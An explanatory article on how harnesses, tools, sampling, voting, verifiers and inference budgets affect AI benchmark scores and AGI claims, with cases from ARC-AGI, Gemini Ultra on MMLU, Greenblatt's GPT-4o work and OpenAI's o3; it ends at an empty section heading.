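# Scaffolding, tools and test-time compute in claimed AGI benchmark milestones

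## What a benchmark score measures: model, harness, tools and inference budget

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and with people, and companies sometimes present a high score as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the breadth of human ability. A score depends on how the model is run as well as on the model itself. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same test, ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the software running the test carried forward only the model's own notes for the lower score, but preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations for the higher one. Both scores are correct because they measure different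 systems built around the same model.

### From question to grade

An invented question illustrates the choices. On the morning of 1 June, a reservoir holds 3,000,000 cubic metres of water. Each day it loses 2% of its contents and then gains 25,000 cubic metres from a stream. On which morning does it first hold less than 2,000,000 cubic metres? The answer is 13 July, 42 days later.

The model is the trained neural network. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed during the test, and it only turns an input into an output. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that controls what input it receives, what information is kept between steps and what actions it may take. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a harness affects a score: it assembles the model's input text, passes the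 model's requests to other programs, interprets the output, retries after errors, summarises earlier work and determines when to stop.

For the reservoir question, the first choice is whether the harness sends the bare question or adds worked examples and an instruction to proceed day by day. The harness can also use retrieval, fetching documents during the test and adding them to what the model reads. A page on exponential decay would help a little, but a page containing the benchmark's answers would invalidate the test. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left web search out of its experiments because its programming tasks came from public GitHub issues, and a search could have turned up the official fix.

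Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, and the inference budget is the limit set on it. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers offer a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how long this continues. A model that must reply at once can only estimate the date. If it can write a few thousand words first, it can step through all 42 days, though it may make an arithmetic mistake at each one.

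A tool is any outside program the model can call, such as a code interpreter or web search. An interpreter removes most of those slips because the model can write a short loop and read off the date. The question then tests whether the model can set up the calculation. ARC Prize drew the same distinction when it also ran Astra with code execution. It described those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and noted that its human test-takers had no code interpreter.

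Memory matters little for one short question but a great deal for a task of several hundred steps, because a long task outgrows the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The harness may then delete the oldest material or use compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter record so that the model can continue. What it keeps affects every later step. Fan and colleagues compared several such policies, including one that replaces old tool results with short placeholders and another that has the same model write a running summary.

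The number of attempts, or samples, can change a score even when the model stays the same. Suppose the model finds 13 July in 40% of independent samples, and its wrong answers scatter over many other dates. With one sample, its chance of credit is 40%. If the rules accept a correct answer in any sample, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64% with two samples and 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, with five. The effect also appears in published results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four.

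If any correct attempt counts, the grader, who already knows the solution, picks out the right answer. A system that must submit one answer needs its own way to choose. With majority voting, the harness draws many samples and submits the most common answer. In the reservoir problem, 13 July would almost certainly win a vote of a hundred samples, since no wrong date comes close to 40%, and a model that is usually wrong would get full credit. The method fails when one mistake is more common than the correct answer. If the model tends to count 1 June as day one, it will usually answer 12 July, and drawing more samples will make that wrong answer more likely to win.

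A verifier is a program, model or person that checks candidate answers and picks among them. Here a program could compute the volume on the proposed date and on the day before. If the program made no errors, the system would need only one correct sample out of five, and it would reach 92% with a single submitted answer. A refinement loop is a harness that feeds the result of the check back to the model for another try. The verifier may then contribute a large share of the success, and whoever wrote it needed to know how to recognize a correct answer.

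Grading is the last step. If the grader requires an exact text match, "July 13" fails when the expected answer is "13 July", and a harness that reformats the output can allow a correct answer to be marked correct.

### Whether the harness belongs in the measurement

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a study of a software-engineering leaderboard, treats each entry as a model paired with a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues write the score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. A company choosing a coding assistant should test the model and harness together, because it will use both, but someone ranking models needs to separate their effects. For ranking models, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running the same models under several scaffolds. It recommends treating the scaffold as part of the measured system only when the deployed combination is being studied.

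One objection is that separating the model from the harness is artificial, because people hardly ever use a bare model. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is true of deployment, but they argue that readers take leaderboards as rankings of models, and that such a ranking is uninformative if the harness changes between entries. They would either use one harness for all models or vary both the model and the harness and report the effect of each.

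Using the same harness for every model has a drawback, since any design will suit some models better than others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, addresses this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance calls for identical grading in every comparison, but lets the purpose of the test determine how far to standardise prompts and settings. A prompt that works badly with a model gives little information about what the model could do with a better one. OpenAI made a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-3 some weeks before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026): "Benchmarks rarely measure AI models in isolation." The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to high and low scores.

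### What a full score report states

No settled standard exists for reporting these choices. The US standards agency NIST, introducing draft guidance in January 2026, wrote in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Several groups have proposed partial checklists. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, offer thirteen items for academic papers, but none of the thirteen titles mentions cost or training on similar tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations, including any limits on time or text. Taken together with the steps above, these proposals suggest ten things that a reader needs to know:

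- The model version, by the exact identifier that the provider uses. A family name such as "GPT-6" covers several products.
- Training on similar tasks. ARC Prize found a trace of this in a Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention the benchmark or which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the model.
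- The harness, in enough detail for somebody else to rebuild it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives no credit for a prose description of the test environment and asks for an identifier of the exact software build.
- The tools, including search and retrieval, or a statement that the model had none.
- The number of samples per question.
- How the system selected its answer from those samples, whether by voting, with a verifier or through a person's choice.
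- The reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives the maximum score at any effort, so neighbouring figures may come from different settings.
- The cost, in money, time or amount of text processed. ARC Prize calculates it from the provider's retail prices.
- The test set, including its size and whether the questions were public.
- Who ran the test: the developer, the benchmark's owner or an outside party.

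Academic papers often omit even the simpler items. Gringras and Salahshoor audited studies of language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Among the full-text papers they obtained on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether the mode was on or off. Only 18.4% of all full-text papers gave the date of the test. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. AGI claims also generalize from one configuration to a whole technology, but these percentages cannot be carried over to them because the audit had full texts for only about a quarter of its papers and did not cover company announcements.

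### The ARC-AGI series

Many of the best-known AGI claims rest on ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that began in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run the series and its contests. Its donors include AI laboratories, but its *Official Testing Policy* denies sponsors any access to hidden tasks or influence over results.

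ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids, in a format described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Each task shows a few pairs of grids, typically two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The puzzles require only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, not language or factual knowledge. ARC Prize accepts an answer only if every cell is correct. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but combines several interacting rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games.

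Public tasks are open to anyone, including companies gathering training data, so ARC Prize keeps others back. Commercial models run on their providers' computers, which means that the tasks have to travel there. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set for this purpose. It requires providers to agree that they will retain no data, and it acknowledges that some leakage is possible all the same. A separate private set serves the prize contests, and very few people have access to it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* give the sizes:

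| Data set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 |

"Human level" on these tests can mean how well individuals do or what a group solves between them. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, so the group's score is 100% by design. Individual attempts succeeded on 66% of the grids attempted. A system scoring 80% would therefore exceed the individual rate but fall well short of the group's.

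ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Having many existing skills would therefore not be enough, and the efficiency condition makes the inference budget relevant. The first ARC-AGI-1 contest, in 2020, showed why the budget matters. The best entry solved about 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly through brute-force search, in which a program tries combinations of operations until one fits the examples. ARC Prize excluded the tasks solved in that contest from the evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2, and since then it has reported a cost beside each score.

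### Milestone claims

A milestone claim is a public statement that a benchmark result marks human-level ability or the arrival of AGI. When OpenAI launched Astra, it quoted Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That is a milestone claim, though limited to one test. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further the same day. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that he told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. The article does not tie his remark to a particular score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* did make that connection, describing OpenAI as declaring the AGI era based on the 99.9% score.

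When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after testing Astra it said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It explained that the test is narrow because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh objected more broadly. He said that ARC-AGI-3 covers one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that the word "general" probably means no single test for AGI will ever exist.

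## Combining many samples: Gemini Ultra on MMLU and GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had beaten human experts on the MMLU exam. Six months later, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve half of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Both results depended on sampling a model many times. Google took a vote among 32 samples per question, while Greenblatt drew about 8,000 samples per puzzle and used a program to test them.

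### Google's claim about MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and was "the first model to outperform human experts" on the exam. They attributed the score to a "new benchmark approach", which they said let the model think more carefully about difficult questions.

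The benchmark's creators estimated the human score at 89.8%. In *Gemini*, the model's technical report, Google's Gemini Team (2023) gave scores for several ways of running the exam. In the usual format, the model sees five worked examples and then answers once. A "greedy" answer is also a single answer, for which the model picks the most likely continuation at each step, in this case without writing out its reasoning. In the other two methods, the model produces 32 sampled answers, reasoning before each one.

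| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Greedy answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoning samples, plain vote | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 reasoning samples, "uncertainty-routed" vote | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 by almost three points with the routed vote but lost by about the same margin in the five-example format, where it also scored six points below the human experts. Only one of its four scores supports the claim about human experts, and that score exceeds theirs by a quarter of a point.

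The technical report compared the models under both prompting methods, but Google's publicity did not always do so. On a later version of its Gemini page, Google compared Gemini's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4% from the five-example format, and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed. New Atlas repeated both numbers and called Gemini the first model to outperform both the experts and GPT-4.

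### The arithmetic of voting

Take a question with two options and a model whose samples are independent, each correct with probability p. A vote of 33 samples gives the right answer when at least 17 are right (an odd number rules out ties). The probability of that is

P = Σ C(33, i) pⁱ (1 − p)³³⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 17 to i = 33,

where C(33, i) is the number of ways to choose which i samples are correct. If p is 60%, the vote is right about 88% of the time. If p is 40%, the vote is right only about 12% of the time. Voting therefore magnifies whatever tendency the model already has.

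The effect of majority voting on a benchmark score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. One sample per question scores 55% on average, and 33 votes score about 69%. With more votes the score approaches 75%, because the majority answer is then almost always wrong on the remaining quarter. If the two kinds of question were equally common, voting would not change the total. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, in general, accuracy under majority voting converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. The harness can raise this limit by weighting votes with scores from a second model, if correct answers score higher on average.

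With four options, as on MMLU, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if no wrong option is more popular. The gains also vary by subject. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, the Gemini Team raised Gemini Ultra's score from 59.4% with one sample to 62.4% with a vote among 32 samples. Scores rose about four points in art and design but did not improve in the humanities and social sciences.

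### Uncertainty-routed voting, step by step

A plain vote was worth very little to Gemini Ultra on MMLU, just one point more than a greedy answer. Google's "uncertainty-routed" method changed what happened when the samples disagreed:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. The harness counts the answers and finds the share that went to the most common one.
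3. If the share exceeds a threshold, the harness submits that answer.
4. Otherwise it discards the vote and submits the model's greedy answer, given without written reasoning.

If the threshold were 60% and 25 of the 32 samples chose option B, the harness would submit B. If 14 chose B, 10 chose C and 8 chose D, B would have only 44% of the samples, so the harness would submit the greedy answer instead, even if that answer were A, which no sample chose.

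The published scores show how much each branch contributed. Routed and greedy answers differ only on questions where the samples agreed, so the whole six-point gain over greedy answering came from those questions. The five-point gain over plain voting came from questions where the samples disagreed, because routed and voted answers are otherwise the same. When the samples disagreed, Gemini Ultra did worse with written reasoning and a vote than with its immediate answer, which offset five of the six points that plain voting gained where they agreed.

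Google set the threshold for each model using MMLU's separate validation questions. This is ordinary practice, but it means the harness was tuned to MMLU before the test began. Google did the same for GPT-4, but routing didn't raise its score above the roughly 87.3% it had already reached with a plain vote, so GPT-4 apparently didn't have the weakness that routing corrected in Gemini Ultra.

### Microsoft's reply with GPT-4

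Microsoft responded the same month. Its *Steering at the Frontier* reports that company researchers spent a couple of days adapting Medprompt, a method developed for medical exams, and raised GPT-4's score to 90.10%, 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra's.

*promptbase*, Microsoft's public collection of prompting scripts, explains how Medprompt works. For each test question, a separate model finds similar questions in a training set, and the harness adds them to the prompt as worked examples, with reasoning written by GPT-4. The harness then asks GPT-4 the test question several times, shuffling the options each time, and submits the answer least affected by the shuffling. Five calls per question gave 89.1% on MMLU, and 20 calls gave 89.56%.

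Quadrupling the number of calls had raised the score by less than half a point, so the researchers tried adapting the method to the type of question. Some MMLU subjects test facts that require no reasoning, and the team suspected that long reasoning hurt performance there. Medprompt+ adds ten prompts for a direct answer, plus a screening call in which GPT-4 judges whether the question needs a "scratch-pad". The reasoned answers count double in the final tally if GPT-4 says yes, and half if it says no. Microsoft labelled the result as using 31 calls, which fits 20 reasoned answers, ten direct ones and the screening call.

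Medprompt+ and Google's routing both rely on the observation that reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others, and Microsoft acknowledged the similarity. The companies' top scores do not show which model was better. Microsoft could not have run Gemini Ultra through Medprompt+ because Google had not yet released the model. Outsiders could not immediately reproduce Microsoft's result because Medprompt+ used confidence scores that OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide. Microsoft's reply did show that a harness could add almost four points to GPT-4's usual 86.4%, a larger gain than the lead Google had advertised.

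The answer key was also too unreliable for margins this small. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 questions. They estimated that 6.49% of the full set contain errors, such as a wrong official answer or two correct options, which is about 27 times the gap between Gemini Ultra's score and the human experts' score. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors, and removing those questions moved one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from sixteenth place to first. On some subjects, models scored as well or better on faulty questions than on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest the models may have memorised the official answers.

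MMLU has since lost most of its value for comparing leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the benchmarks on which frontier systems meet or exceed the human level. Scores are also close together on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question, where the top 15 models scored between 87% and 91.2% in early 2026. Elaborate prompting has lost some of its value too. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, trained to reason at length before answering, beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on medical questions without any special prompting. Adding worked examples made o1-preview perform worse. Combining several of its answers still helped, but at considerable cost.

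### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

Greenblatt began his project after a colleague suggested that language models could surely beat the best existing score on ARC-AGI. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) describes six days of work on a system that had GPT-4o write a very large number of programs. He also disputes Chollet's view that large language models are "not really synthesizing new programs on the fly".

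For each puzzle, Greenblatt's harness asked GPT-4o for a Python function that would turn any input grid into its output. It worked as follows:

1. The harness showed GPT-4o the puzzle as an image and in several text forms. These listed the colour at each coordinate, the connected shapes and, when the grids were the same size, the cells that changed between input and output.
2. The prompt, about 30,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), included examples of step-by-step reasoning that Greenblatt had written by hand. He prepared one set for puzzles where the grid changes size and another for the rest.
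3. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle, and the harness ran each one on the example pairs.
4. The harness picked the 12 programs that came closest, showed GPT-4o what they had actually produced, and asked for corrections. This gave about 3,000 more programs.
5. Programs that reproduced every example then voted on the new grid, and the harness submitted the three most common outputs.

The text versions of the grids mattered because GPT-4o processed images of them poorly. Greenblatt found that it could not read the colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12 cells. The model also made frequent off-by-one errors in its code.

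The system solved 50% of 100 puzzles chosen at random from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of five points. Allowing two submissions instead of three reduced the score to 48%. It solved 72% of 100 puzzles from the easier training set, compared with 85% for crowd workers. No one had measured human performance on the evaluation puzzles, but Greenblatt guessed it might be around 70%.

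He also measured some of the components separately:

| Prompt and number of programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, 1,024 | 25% |
| Separate prompts by grid size, with coordinates, 1,024 | 27% |
| A variant of the same, 1,024 | 28% |
| Improved prompt listing changed cells, 1,024 | 30% |
| Improved prompt, 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts together, 5,120 | 37% |
| All four prompts, plus about 3,000 corrections | 50% |

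With 100 puzzles, one percentage point is one puzzle, so the small differences between prompts are weak evidence. The correction step solved 13 more puzzles, a gain that is much less likely to be due to chance. This step resembles the refinement loops that later teams built around stronger models.

Greenblatt fitted a line to the results and found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. On that trend, the improved prompt would need about 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without corrections, and the basic prompt would need 1.5 million. The complete system would need about two million to reach 70%. The longest extrapolations are shaky because Greenblatt expected the trend to fail within ten further doublings, and the estimate for the basic prompt is more than ten doublings beyond its largest test.

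Greenblatt's claim to a record needed correction. The previous best, 34%, came from a private test set, and readers pointed out that earlier systems had scored about as well as his on the public puzzles. Greenblatt agreed and wrote that he would not have claimed the record had he known. OpenAI might also have trained GPT-4o on the public puzzles. ARC Prize's verified leaderboard was a better test because it uses 100 semi-private tasks. The system scored 43% there with 2,048 programs per puzzle, which Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, described as the state of the art. GPT-4o alone had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. The system therefore kept most of its improvement on puzzles that were not public.

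### At least one correct sample

Voting would have failed on most of these puzzles, because GPT-4o's programs were usually wrong. Greenblatt needed only a few good ones. If each sample is correct with probability p, and samples are independent, then all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 1%, this is about 6% with 6 samples and over 99.9% with 1,024, the two sample counts OpenAI used when it tested o3 on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. A model that almost always fails on a single sample can thus almost always produce at least one correct answer in 1,024 samples.

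The formula applies to one question at a time, and p varies across the questions in a benchmark. Where p is zero, no number of samples helps. As the number of samples grows, the model first solves the puzzles it gets right one time in ten, then those it gets right one time in a hundred, and so on. If the success rates are spread evenly across powers of ten, each doubling of the number of samples adds about the same number of solved puzzles, which would explain the straight line in Greenblatt's results.

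Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but the system still has to choose which answer to submit. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured both steps with a small Llama model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. At least one sample was correct on 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and on 98.44% with 10,000. When the system had to choose one answer, by voting or with a model trained to score solutions, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

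Greenblatt's harness could find correct programs because every ARC puzzle includes example pairs, and a Python interpreter can quickly check whether a program reproduces them. Most exam questions, such as an MMLU question about medieval history, have no examples that can be used to test an answer this way, so Google and Microsoft had to rely on agreement among samples and on the model's own confidence.

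### When the verifier makes mistakes

A program can pass every example and still be wrong. Suppose the rule is to turn the largest shape red, but in every example the largest shape is also the leftmost. A program that turns the leftmost shape red will pass, but may fail on the new grid. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is called a false positive.

False positives limit the accuracy that more samples can achieve. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct and f the chance that it is wrong but the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and the harness submits the first accepted answer, that answer is correct with probability p/(p + f), however many samples the harness draws. If p is 1% and f is 0.5%, the limit is 67%, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect verifier. A stronger model with p at 30% and the same f would have a limit of 98%.

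Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests, which are fairly limited, as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced fewer correct programs and had a higher rate of false positives. As a result, some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

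The number of samples worth drawing was also small. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of one and subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed. Under realistic penalties, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. When the penalty was larger than the value of a correct program, the best number for a weak model could be zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to have passed by luck.

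These findings do not transfer directly to Greenblatt's system, which chose its answer by a vote among all the passing programs instead of submitting the first one. If p is 1% and f is 0.5%, 1,024 samples contain about ten correct programs and five false positives, and the correct output will usually win the vote. Combining the two methods therefore avoids the ceiling on puzzles where the correct output is the most common one among the passing programs. Where a particular misreading of the examples is more common, extra samples make the wrong output more certain to win, as in a plain vote.

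A verifier's accuracy also depends on the model it checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises teams that use automated checks for safety decisions to remeasure the error rate whenever the underlying model changes. It also warns against assuming that a majority vote of model judges will be correct.

### Who solved the puzzles

The argument over Greenblatt's result was mostly about who deserved the credit. He had written the prompts, designed the grid encodings, chosen the correction step and built the selection code. Some readers concluded that a person who knew ARC well had worked out how to solve it and used GPT-4o for part of the work. Greenblatt said that "performance is due to scale and 6 days of iteration". In reply to readers, he accepted some of the credit but said the method would not have worked without GPT-4o or a model about as good. He compared his contribution to teaching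 a student, and to giving someone with poor eyesight a better view of the page.

Chollet instead saw the system as a form of search. In remarks that a reader quoted beneath the post, he said that anyone who generates many programs, runs them and keeps those that work is "doing program synthesis". Such searches are difficult because the number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length. In his account, a language model guides the search towards promising programs, and exact checking determines which programs work. He called the combination of a language model and a code interpreter "neurosymbolic" because it joins a neural network to explicit rules or programs. On this view, Greenblatt's result supported Chollet's position, because the language model had needed a search procedure around it.

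Greenblatt replied that if any use of a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, "there isn't any interesting weight behind the claim" that neurosymbolic methods are necessary. Human programmers are also much worse without an interpreter, but nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. One reader answered that the claim did have content, because a model that produced the finished grid directly from the puzzle, without writing a program, would refute it.

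The more substantial disagreement was about learning. Greenblatt argued that three statements cannot all be true: that solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning during the test, that choosing among some 6,000 programs is not learning, and that language models never learn during a test. He accepted the first two and rejected the third. He pointed out that 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples to get so close. This is a good argument against the view that the model contributed only memorised material, though Greenblatt acknowledged that it would be weaker if GPT-4o had seen the puzzles in training. It does not show that GPT-4o learned well, and Greenblatt, who described the model as "very dumb" compared with a person, did not think it had.

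Greenblatt's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much the human engineering contributed. On his trend line, the basic prompt would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to match what the finished system did with about 8,000, so six days of engineering replaced a nearly 200-fold increase in sampling. Even if that figure is off by a large factor, the engineering mattered a great deal. GPT-4o's contribution can't be estimated in the same way, because Greenblatt never ran the finished system with a weaker model.

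For a claim about general intelligence, the kind of help a model gets matters more than the amount. A better image of the grid would help with many tasks, but using separate prompts for ARC puzzles that change the grid's size helps only with ARC. Greenblatt considered splitting the puzzles into more categories, each with its own tools, but said this "somewhat defeats the point of ARC-AGI". He also doubted that the benchmark was a good measure of progress towards transformative AI, because such effort could raise the score without improving performance on realistic work.

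### Evolving programs, and ARC-AGI-1 since

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, used the approach with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. His system borrowed from genetic algorithms by having the model write many Python functions, then derive new ones from the better ones over successive generations. ARC Prize verified a score of 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, where Sonnet 3.5 alone scored 14%. A team from MIT and Cornell reached 47.5% on the same leaderboard. Berman's starting model was stronger than GPT-4o, so his lead over Greenblatt's 43% can't be credited to the evolutionary method alone.

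The record lasted two weeks. Berman recalled in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that a preview of OpenAI's o3 then beat it "handily". The Decoder treats that result, over 75%, as a turning point after which laboratories began to tune their systems to ARC's logic. Costs have also fallen. The company Poetiq has since used an open OpenAI model to build a system that scores above 40% on ARC-AGI-1, close to Greenblatt's verified score, for less than a cent per puzzle.

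## OpenAI's o3 in December 2024: ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, the last day of a twelve-day series of announcements, OpenAI presented o3, an unreleased successor to o1. It had trained both models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o alone had scored 5%, and about 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems of which other models solved less than 2%. Four months later, OpenAI released a different model, also called o3. In outside tests, its best complete result on ARC-AGI-1 was 53%, and it solved about 10% of FrontierMath. The December scores were genuine, but they came from the earlier model running with a much larger inference budget.

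### Six samples or 1,024

ARC Prize verified two runs on its 100 semi-private puzzles. It now calls the model in those runs o3-preview.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

The larger run used its extra computation to make more attempts rather than longer ones. Dividing the tokens by the samples gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, or some 40,000 words. The larger run took only about ten times as long, presumably because OpenAI ran many attempts in parallel.

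OpenAI used 170 times as many tokens to gain 11.8 percentage points. That is a little over seven doublings, or about 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt had gained about three points per doubling with GPT-4o, though he started from a much lower score, with more easy puzzles left to solve. At ARC Prize's launch-day price estimate, the smaller run cost about $27 for each puzzle it solved, while the larger run cost about $29,000 for each additional one. But the extra attempts cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

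o3-preview scored higher still on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gives 82.8% for six samples, at a cost of $6,677, and 91.5% for the larger budget. Those puzzles had been online since 2019, so the semi-private scores are better evidence of what the model could do with new ones.

### Three prices for the same run

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize estimated what the runs cost. It has since changed the estimate twice. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a far more expensive OpenAI model. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop said o1-pro was a closer guide to o3's true cost because of the amount of test-time compute involved, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, a reprinted TechCrunch report. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched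 to the much lower price of o3-pro.

| Price used | Per million tokens | Smaller run, total | Larger run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch estimate | $60 | $2,012 | about $3,400 |
| o1-pro, from March 2025 | $600 | about $20,000 | about $34,000 |
| o3-pro, from December 2025 | $80 | $2,680 | about $4,600 |

ARC Prize published no cost for the larger run at launch, so the last column multiplies the token count by each price. The difference in prices explains why published figures for the run's 5.7 billion tokens vary so widely. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) puts the cost at about $346,000, or $3,460 a puzzle. TechCrunch reported about $30,000 a puzzle after the switch to o1-pro prices, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives $4,500.

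Whether the smaller run met ARC Prize's rules also depended on the price used. The public leaderboard admits only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and in December 2024 ARC Prize announced that the 75.7% score qualified. The same run would have cost twice the limit at the o1-pro price, but it qualifies again at the o3-pro price. Not every entry uses the new price. A footnote to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also covers the older tests, still bases one ARC-AGI-2 estimate, apparently o3-preview's, on "partial testing results and o1-pro pricing".

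Claims about falling costs also depend on which price is used for o3-preview. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a high ARC-AGI-1 score fell 390-fold in a year, from o3-preview's $4,500 a puzzle to $11.64 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5%. The fall would be about 300-fold using the launch estimate and about 2,900-fold using the o1-pro price. Prices can also change when the model does not. In June 2025, as Willison (2025) noted, OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80% "for the very same model", and one of its staff credited engineering work on how the company ran it. Token counts are not affected by such price changes, although a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

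### Training on ARC puzzles and choosing among samples

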